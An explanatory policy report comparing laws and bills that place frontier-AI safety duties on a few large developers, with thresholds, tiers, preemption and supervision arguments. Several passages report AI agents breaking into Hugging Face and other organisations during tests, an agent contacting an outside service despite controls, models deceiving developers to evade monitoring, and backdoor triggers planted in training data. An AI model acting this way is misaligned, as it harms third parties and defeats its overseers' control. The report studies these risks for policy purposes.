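# Should AI safety obligations be concentrated on a few frontier developers?

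## What does it mean to concentrate safety duties, and whom do the rules cover?

An AI safety duty is a legal obligation meant to reduce severe harm from artificial intelligence. A company under such a duty may have to test a model before release, publish a plan for managing its risks, guard it against theft, report serious incidents to a government office, or let outsiders audit its work. Most laws and bills on the most severe harms concentrate these duties by placing the heaviest ones on the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, known as frontier models, and requiring little or nothing of everyone else. The alternative is to spread the duties to more developers, to businesses that build on their models, or to both.

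Lawmakers have defined catastrophic risk narrowly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill still before Congress, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carried out a cyberattack or something like a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. This definition ordinarily excludes biased hiring software, which other laws cover.

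### From developer to user

Several parties handle a frontier model before anyone types a question into it. The developer collects data, trains the model on thousands of specialised chips, adjusts its behaviour and tests it. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and whoever holds the file can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model.

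A deployer is an organisation that uses or offers an AI system built on a model, often one that somebody else made. For example, a software firm might rent access to a model and use it to build a note-taking tool for clinics. The firm is a deployer, and so is a clinic that buys the tool. The doctor who dictates the notes is the user. One company can hold several of these positions at once. OpenAI trains its own models and also runs ChatGPT, the consumer product built on them.

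The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider". Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to third parties, so the deployer is the developer, and the bill puts no duty on the clinic or the software firm. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, and several of the bill's duties cover that use.

### The main kinds of duty

The lightest duties concern disclosure. A *frontier AI framework* is a company's written protocol for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. It defines which capabilities would count as dangerous and explains how the company tests for them, secures the model weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A developer publishes a *transparency report* alongside the model it covers. The report describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, the developer's risk assessments, and their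 results.

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one occurred. It lists four kinds of incident: someone accesses, changes or copies out the model's weights without authorisation; a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; the developer loses control of the model; or the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

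Two further duties involve outsiders. A compliance auditor checks whether the company did what its own framework promises, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass. An independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses, assesses whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the benchmark is that mitigation must be adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill leaves the method for measuring those benefits and that risk mostly to regulation and to the verifiers themselves.

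The most intrusive rules let the government decide whether a model may run. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would last 30 days, with one possible extension, and developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government similar access for up to 30 days. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

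### Three ways to trigger a duty

Every duty needs a test for when it applies. A model-based rule looks at a property of the model, nearly always training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into making it. Engineers commonly estimate this for a language model as about six operations for each parameter in use and each token (word fragment) of training text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 10^26 operations, the line in the American statutes. One with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens comes to about 10^25, the European line. Later training counts as well under the FRONTIER Act, which adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. Developers can calculate the figure in advance, but many do not publish it, so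 outsiders often have to estimate which models have crossed a line.

Entity-based rules apply to companies based on their characteristics, usually revenue or spending but possibly market value. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would create federal charters, subject to congressional approval, for AI companies worth $1 billion or more, according to *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), an article from the telecommunications news outlet Broadband Breakfast.

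Use-based rules depend on what the AI is for rather than on either of these. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 attached duties to systems that help decide matters such as jobs and loans, whatever the size of the underlying model. Colorado replaced that law in May 2026 with one centered on notices to the people affected. Part of the EU's AI Act is also use-based, with its own list of high-risk applications.

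Lawmakers often combine the tests. American rules usually set a compute threshold, then add a revenue threshold above which heavier duties begin. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, applies both tests to a single system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies only to systems whose training cost more than $100 million, valued at what American cloud companies charge. A company that provides such a system to others is covered only if the system brought in $500 million or more during the previous year.

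### How many developers, and which link in the chain

"Regulating the big labs" involves deciding how many developers a law covers and whether its duties fall on developers or on the deployers further down the chain. People tend to conflate these two decisions, but a legislature can make either one without the other.

California's frontier law, SB 53, covers few developers and no deployers. The EU's AI Act imposes documentation duties on providers of general-purpose models and adds safety duties for a smaller group with very large models. Separate chapters cover the providers and deployers of high-risk applications. Colorado's original act covered both developers and deployers, with no compute threshold. A law could also cover every developer in the country, down to a university group, and still exempt every deployer. So someone who argues that responsibility belongs with those who build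 models has taken a position on whether to cover deployers, but not on whether a start-up with 20 employees should have the same duties as Google.

The distinction also affects how Washington and the states divide responsibility for regulation. The FRONTIER Act would limit what states can require of frontier developers but leave states free to regulate deployers and users.

### Who falls above each line

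The table shows the four enacted regimes and the two federal texts with the most detailed tiers. Broadband Breakfast describes the main duties for the three states. No source names companies for each regime, so the last column is inferred.

| Law or bill | Coverage threshold | Main duties | Companies above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developer: a model above 10^26 operations. Large frontier developer: also more than $500M revenue a year | All: transparency reports, incident reports. Large: published risk framework, summaries of risk from internal use. Whistleblower protection | Large tier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (inferred) |
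| New York RAISE Act (effective January 2027) | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500M revenue a year | Safety disclosures, incident reports, oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | The same five (inferred) |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Probably the same two lines as California | Frontier safeguards, with an independent compliance audit every year from 2028 | The same five (inferred) |
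| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | A presumption above 10^25 operations; the European Commission can designate other models; no revenue test | Model evaluation and adversarial testing, risk mitigation, serious-incident reports, cybersecurity | The same five, and probably Mistral and some Chinese developers that supply the EU (inferred) |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers (proposed) | A model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report per model, incident reports; subject to emergency orders | Every company in the two rows below, plus any laboratory with a model that large and little revenue (no names) |
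| FRONTIER Act, large (proposed) | Also more than $50M revenue and at least $1B AI spending over 36 months | The above, plus published framework, annual compliance audit, registration, reports on internal use | No firm inference possible for companies in this tier alone |
| FRONTIER Act, very large (proposed) | Also more than $5B revenue and at least $10B AI spending over 36 months | The above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation | Probably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (inferred) |
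| Anthropic's draft bill (private draft) | Very large models, and either more than $500M AI revenue or more than $1B AI research spending a year | Testing, safety plans, public model reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation | Probably the same five (inferred) |

Hendrix (2026) wrote in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that an earlier federal draft, which set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue for companies that have trained a frontier model, would capture "firms including" OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. California and New York combine the same revenue threshold with the same compute threshold, so the list should apply there too. The inference is weaker for Illinois. The federal draft appears to draw on the laws of all three states, which suggests a common threshold but doesn't prove one.

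The word "including" leaves room for other companies. Microsoft and Amazon easily pass any of these revenue tests, so their coverage depends on whether one of their own models has crossed the compute threshold. The same question arises for the large Chinese technology companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer need only operate "in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a foreign company serving American customers.

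The evidence supports the "very large" row even less directly. The bill counts gross revenue from any source, so Google and Meta exceed $5 billion over three years through advertising alone. OpenAI and Anthropic very probably meet both thresholds through their AI business. The inference for xAI depends more on the bill's rule that affiliates' revenue and spending are added to the developer's own.

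The dollar thresholds are hard to compare directly because they cover different periods. California counts revenue over one year. The FRONTIER Act counts revenue and spending over 36 months and recalculates both on the first day of each month. Its "large" threshold is therefore equivalent to roughly $17 million of revenue and $333 million of AI spending a year, and its "very large" threshold to about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion.

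Whether a rule joins its revenue and spending tests with "and" or "or" matters as much as the amounts. A developer with a model above 10^26 operations, $100 million in annual revenue and $600 million in annual AI spending would count as large under the FRONTIER Act, but it would not face California's heavier duties and would fall below both of Anthropic's thresholds. A research laboratory with a model of the same size, $2 billion in annual spending and no product to sell would be in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, because that bill requires both revenue and spending, but Anthropic's framework would cover it because meeting either test is enough.

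### The FRONTIER Act

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identified the frontier-model provisions as the most important for many developers and deployers. The draft placed heavy duties on only one tier, large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explained that those companies would have had to publish a framework and hire licensed independent auditors every six months. The transparency and audit rules would have lapsed after three years unless Congress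 renewed them.

On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a reworked version of the frontier part as H.R. 9925. One of the four, Representative Scott Franklin, described its targets as a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The new bill replaced the single tier with three. Each higher tier carries every duty of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

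Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It would have to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

A large frontier developer would also write, publish and comply with a framework. Each year it would pay a third party to audit that compliance. The auditor could have no other financial ties to the company, and its payment could not depend on the result. The company would register with a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and could not legally develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration. It would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal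 use of frontier models, by default every three months.

Very large frontier developers would retain an independent verification organisation on a continuing basis. The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The framework and the annual audit would fall due one year after enactment, but the verification duty could start later, because it begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier that can take on a client.

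The emergency power applies regardless of tier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model, or its use of one, after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, which would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Developers that violate any of these duties could face civil penalties.

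### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated its own bill among members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note of 5 November, calls it an early, private draft that turns a policy framework the company published in June into statutory text. The $500 million and $1 billion thresholds come from that framework, so the bill's thresholds may differ.

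The duties in Anthropic's draft resemble those of the FRONTIER Act, including a 72-hour deadline for outside evaluators to report an imminent risk. The two texts differ on how the government could stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order and could not issue one itself. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, involve harm on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act's definition, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

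### Preemption

Both federal texts would preempt, or displace, some state law. A federal *ceiling* stops states from adding their own requirements in the area it covers. A federal *floor* overrides only weaker state rules and lets stricter ones stand. The difference determines whether a frontier developer faces one set of duties nationwide or whether California, New York and Illinois can each require more.

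Earlier attempts at preemption reached far beyond frontier models. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on when federal law overrides a statute like Colorado's. None of these steps is an act of Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that the executive branch cannot preempt state AI law on its own (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State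 AI Laws*, 2026).

State bills have met federal resistance even without preemption. Utah's HB 286 used the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

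The Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let them regulate a model's use after deployment. In a July commentary, *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but harmful on balance as written because that clause was so broad. The sponsors narrowed it in Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, which would bar only "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep authority over generally applicable law, protections for minors, rules for deployers and users, and state procurement. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the June version, now backs the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

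Trahan's section-by-section summary suggests that the clause covers existing statutes despite the word "new", since it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of its targets. The summary mentions no three-year limit. That limit is in the June draft, although people still confuse the two texts in debate. At a Washington panel on 1 December, Utah's Doug Fiefia, who wrote HB 286, criticised a three-year freeze in what *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) calls the proposed Frontier AI Act.

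### Where the federal bills stand in December 2026

No federal frontier-safety statute exists yet. The House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a bill tracker's record from September, lists no later action. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for a committee session in September to amend and vote on it, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He also wanted new language on containment, after an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

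The midterm elections of 3 November then changed who will write the next version. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that turns the ceiling into a floor. It would also expand independent verification, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November, so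 the table uses the thresholds in the July bill, which could still change.

Under a federal floor, someone must decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one, and the outline doesn't say who. At the December panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued for a single standard across all 50 states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest protections the states have adopted. Representative Ted Lieu, newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, has said he would reject a federal ceiling, and he is drafting a testing, auditing and disclosure bill that would also set a floor.

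Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act would need to be reintroduced under a new number. Any version would go to a Republican president for signature. Crowell & Moring expect Democrats to push for frontier-safety legislation but consider its scope and timing uncertain.

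## Why put the heavier duties on a few developers?

The idea of a separate regime for a few laboratories goes back at least to July 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed rules for highly capable general-purpose models that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because most of the precautions they wanted have to be taken before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. As a first approximation, they suggested covering models trained with more computing power than perhaps any before them. In a footnote, they put that at about 10^26 operations, the number now in the American statutes.

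Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed. Safeguards on a released model are unreliable, because users keep finding ways around them. And models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. Rules for hospitals or power companies would miss much of this danger, because the people most likely to misuse a model are criminals and hostile governments, which no sector regulator supervises. They therefore called for safety standards, reporting to government and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. They reserved licensing for activities where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate.

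In a summary published under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected the rules to apply to only a "handful of well-resourced companies" and to place little or no burden on anyone else. They disclosed that some of the paper's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and called readers' suspicion of those ties "healthy".

Supporters of this approach now rely on roughly five arguments, but only three of them favour regulating a few developers more heavily than the rest. Those three concern where new risks appear, what compliance costs and how many companies a regulator can watch. The other two, about developers' knowledge and clear responsibility, are reasons to regulate developers of any size instead of deployers.

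### New risks appear first in the largest laboratories

Among models of a given type, training compute correlates strongly with capability. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops they held in 2023, concluded that new capabilities would probably emerge first in the models trained with the most compute. If so, a law aimed at the largest training runs would cover the first models to develop a new dangerous capability, and until those models are released, the danger may exist nowhere else.

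Events in 2026 support putting heavier duties on a few developers. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of five major banks to brief them on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had declined to release to the public. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, Anthropic's internal tests had shown that the model could find hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human effort. Anthropic chose to give a small group of vetted companies access for defensive work, but a less careful company could have chosen differently.

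Other incidents that year caused harm outside the laboratory. OpenAI found in July that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had probably attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models, including one internal model, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In September an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside service despite controls meant to prevent it, and OpenAI stopped the run. All of this happened during testing or training, so a rule that applied only when a company released a product or a customer used one would have applied too late.

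The incidents are weaker evidence about other developers. A company needs many capable agents to have an accident like the one at Hugging Face, and outsiders usually learn of such an accident only if someone notices and discloses it. The lack of similar reports therefore doesn't show that smaller developers are safe. The incidents also happened while California's SB 53 was in force, which almost certainly covered both companies. Its main duties are to publish and report, so the incidents are better evidence of where the risk is than of whether concentrated duties reduce it.

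The argument also depends on the largest laboratories reaching new capabilities well before other developers. If developers outside the rules could match a new capability within weeks, testing it at the largest laboratories first would achieve little. The argument applies only to new and severe risks. Toner and Fist pointed out that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not mainly come from the most advanced systems, so a law confined to the frontier would neglect them.

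### What only the developer can find or fix

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue against rules that apply only to the use of AI, because training builds some dangerous properties into a model that users have little ability to detect or deal with. For example, someone could plant text in the training data that makes the model malfunction when a particular phrase appears. A clinic that buys a note-taking tool can check whether a note matches the consultation, but it cannot check for this kind of fault. If the danger is that a model will deceive or blackmail its users, it makes little sense to put the duty on those users.

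Ball and Ramakrishnan use HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025, to illustrate what happens when a law ignores this. The bill would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions such as hiring and lending. They read its definition of a decision as broad enough to cover an employer that advertises a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Business users would also have had to answer technical questions that expert researchers might struggle with. HB 1709 is an imperfect test because it addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, but it does show how quickly a duty on users multiplies the number of people who must comply.

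The case for putting heavier duties on developers is stronger when they use their own unreleased models to write code or run experiments, because there is no deployer or customer to regulate.

The case for putting heavier duties on developers assumes that they know their models better than anyone and can change them, which is only partly true. Anderljung and colleagues noted that users often find capabilities the developer missed. Asking a language model to reason step by step turned out to improve its performance substantially, and years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found a string of characters that made it malfunction. Customers also retrain models on their own data and connect them to other tools, which can add capabilities the developer never tested. Sometimes the danger depends entirely on the context. A persuasive paragraph that is harmless in an office memo is harmful in a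 propaganda campaign, and the developer may not be able to tell which one it is for.

The premise fails most clearly for open-weight models. A developer can correct or withdraw a model that it serves from its own machines, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards. Duties that apply before publication still make sense and arguably matter more. Duties to monitor and correct the model after publication must either be assigned to someone else or dropped.

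The developer knows the most about its model, which also gives it the best chance to hide the model's faults. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but that their incentives do not match the public interest. It recommends setting broad principles first, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies meet them, and writing detailed rules as the government learns more. If developers' incentives did match the public interest, the case for imposing any legal duty would be much weaker.

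### Regulating the company instead of the model

Many safety failures at a laboratory are unrelated to the properties of any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that lets a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolishes the internal committee meant to prevent such failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, if one is a highly capable agent and the other knows something about biological weapons that the first doesn't.

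From this they conclude that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, and that a company's own characteristics should determine whether it is covered. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration.

Much of their case is against using training compute as the trigger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Reasoning models also improve when they get more computing power while answering, which a count of training operations does not measure. The count is also hard to define, so two states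 could write the same number into law and still disagree about which models it covers. It could include or exclude the computation that produced artificial training data, a failed run that the company restarted, or learning that continues after release.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject the alternative of triggering duties when a model shows a dangerous capability, because it would reward companies for not looking for such capabilities. They prefer regular disclosures covering everything the company is training, storing or running, plus a report before any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. This avoids having to decide whether an altered model counts as a new one.

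They compare bank regulation with drug regulation. Drugs do not usually become riskier after they leave the factory, so regulators approve them one product at a time. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if something fails elsewhere in the bank, so regulators watch the whole institution. An AI service that updates constantly and faces new attacks every week looks more like a bank.

The o1-mini example is persuasive against compute thresholds, but it doesn't weaken the claim that new capabilities appear first at frontier companies, since OpenAI made both models. Spending thresholds have a similar weakness, because a laboratory that found a much cheaper training method could build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that companies change more slowly than models and that legislators can follow those changes more easily. That seems right, but it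 means only that spending thresholds would err less than compute thresholds. They think the risk of companies restructuring to avoid the threshold is manageable, because so few could attempt it unnoticed. They worry more about dangerous capabilities spreading well behind the frontier, and admit that they have no very good answer to that problem.

The FRONTIER Act and the California and New York laws combine the two approaches, and many of their duties cover a company's overall conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that pairing a compute trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

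### Fixed costs weigh less on large companies

A high spending threshold also spares small companies. The main reason to spare them is that some compliance costs, such as writing a risk framework, hiring people who can test for biological misuse and preparing for an audit, are about the same whatever the size of the company. If a duty costs a fixed amount each year, a company with a thousandth of another's revenue spends a thousand times as large a share of its revenue on it.

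Suppose a full set of duties costs $20 million a year, a figure chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not to estimate what any law costs.

| Annual revenue | Share taken by a hypothetical $20M duty |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% |
| $1.67 billion (FRONTIER Act's "very large" line, per year) | 1.2% |
| $500 million (California's line) | 4% |
| $50 million | 40% |
| $16.7 million (FRONTIER Act's "large" line, per year) | 120% |

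The cost would be negligible for the large company but would take two-fifths of the revenue of the company with $50 million. To be in the last row's tier, a company must also spend at least $333 million a year on AI, and $20 million is only 6% of that. For a laboratory funded by investors, spending is a better guide than revenue to what it can afford.

The argument depends on the costs being both large and fixed. Some costs grow with the company, such as testing each new model or monitoring millions of users. If a duty cost every company 1% of revenue, the burden would be the same at any size. The argument is also weaker when the duty is light. A hypothetical transparency report costing $200,000 would take 0.4% of the $50 million company's revenue, which is a weak reason to exempt it. So the cost argument supports tiers, with expensive duties reserved for large companies, much better than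 it supports exempting small ones completely.

Governments could also lower the cost of compliance for small companies instead of exempting them. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies and other support so that licensing would not burden new entrants too much. Few current proposals do this. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models before release, with start-ups and academic systems exempt. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Their support suggests that the largest companies think they can afford such duties, although they may also like them for other reasons, including the effect on competitors.

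The calculation leaves out the harm that the duty prevents. A company that earns $50 million exposes the public to the same risk as Google if it trains an equally dangerous model, and the company's small size is no obvious reason for the public to accept that risk. Exempting small companies makes sense only if they rarely train such models. The cost argument therefore depends on the earlier claim about where severe risks appear.

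### A small regulator can watch a few companies closely

Governments employ few people who understand frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier and argue that a narrow law lets those few experts work where the risk is greatest. A broad law would give the same staff thousands of filings to read, most of them about harmless systems.

The most developed version of this argument is modelled on bank supervision, which in the United States involves more than enforcing written rules. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, describe it as public and private participation in managing financial risk, and as part of a contest between bright-line rules and officials' discretion. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a similar system for AI. A statute would require companies to submit to supervision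 if they engage in activities such as training a model above a compute threshold. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff at any level and observe meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one laboratory to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

Wills argues that supervision suits a field where nobody yet knows what the right rules are. The government can learn by watching and hold off on strict requirements until it has a reason for them. Supervisors would also see what a company does with models it has not released, which matters more after the incidents of 2026. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation can meet the objective, the objective matters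 more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

Continuous supervision takes a lot of people. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014, or 120 to 160 people in total. At the same ratio, supervising five to ten AI companies would take 75 to 200 people, which is realistic for a new agency if it can hire them. Supervising a thousand developers would take an unrealistic 15,000 to 20,000. The author thinks that only three to six American companies work at the frontier, and expects this kind of supervision to become impractical if that number grows much, as it may when capabilities become cheaper to reproduce.

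The small number of companies also affects who should check them. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private verifiers, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggested that with roughly five laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. It was commenting on a framework under which a federal centre must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so a staff shortage could let models be released without the required evaluation.

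*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes starting with government examiners, including a team modelled on the Federal Reserve's. The blueprint covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI expects the examiners' workload to grow with the number of developers and agents, and concedes that the government probably could not examine all of them continuously. It would add private verifiers once there are enough good ones.

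Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, made the case to general readers in an opinion piece that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic, under a title that translates as *AI Companies Need "Close Supervision"*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised outside experts badges, laptops and nearly full access to the company's systems, citing bank supervision as a precedent. Hughes wanted the law to require something similar. He proposed adding stress tests in which a company must show that its staff can override or shut down a system in scenarios the company has not seen in advance. He would also move chief examiners to a different company every three years, while one of the bank regulators allows five.

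Hughes acknowledges that bank supervisors have sometimes seen a danger and done nothing effective about it. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, points to a deeper problem, which is that Congress has never said how safe supervision should make banks. Perfect safety can't be the goal, because it would choke off lending. Without a stated target, people can blame almost any bank failure at least partly on supervisors, as they did in the spring of 2023, and it is hard to tell whether supervision is working. The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against catastrophic risk gives verifiers a target but no way to measure it, and frontier AI lacks the accepted measures of risk that banking and nuclear power have.

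None of the American banks that failed in the spring of 2023 was among the eight that regulators supervised most closely. This may show that intensive supervision works, but it is equally consistent with dangerous banks just below the cutoff getting too little of it. Anyone who uses banking as a model for AI should be prepared for the possibility that dangerous developers just below the cutoff will also get too little supervision.

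Supervision of AI companies would also fail if the agency could not hire people able to challenge the companies' researchers. Wills lists the pay gap between the agency and the companies among the main dangers, because supervisors who hope for a better-paid job at the company they examine may go easy on it. He also worries that a regulator holding several companies' secrets would attract hackers.

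### One party clearly responsible

If an AI system causes a disaster, the developer can blame the deployer, the deployer can blame the user, and all three can blame whoever supplied the data. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave lawyers and economists a standard way to decide who should bear the cost. He argued that the law should generally place it on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost.

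Suppose a fault in a model causes $10 million of expected harm a year, spread evenly over 1,000 deployers. The developer could remove the fault during training for $1 million. Each deployer could instead install a $50,000 filter, for a total of $50 million. If the law makes the deployers pay for the harm, each expects to lose $10,000 and won't buy a $50,000 filter, so the harm continues. The deployers could in theory pay the developer $1,000 each to fix the fault, but a thousand companies would have to find one another, diagnose the problem and agree. If the law makes the developer pay for the harm, it will spend $1 million to remove the fault and avoid $10 million in expected harm.

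The example's conclusion depends on its numbers. If the harm comes from doctors who sign notes without reading them, the clinic can prevent it with a few minutes' attention, while the developer may not be able to prevent it at all. Which party is the cheapest cost avoider depends on the fault, so the principle supports duties on developers for faults that arise in training and on deployers for faults that arise in use.

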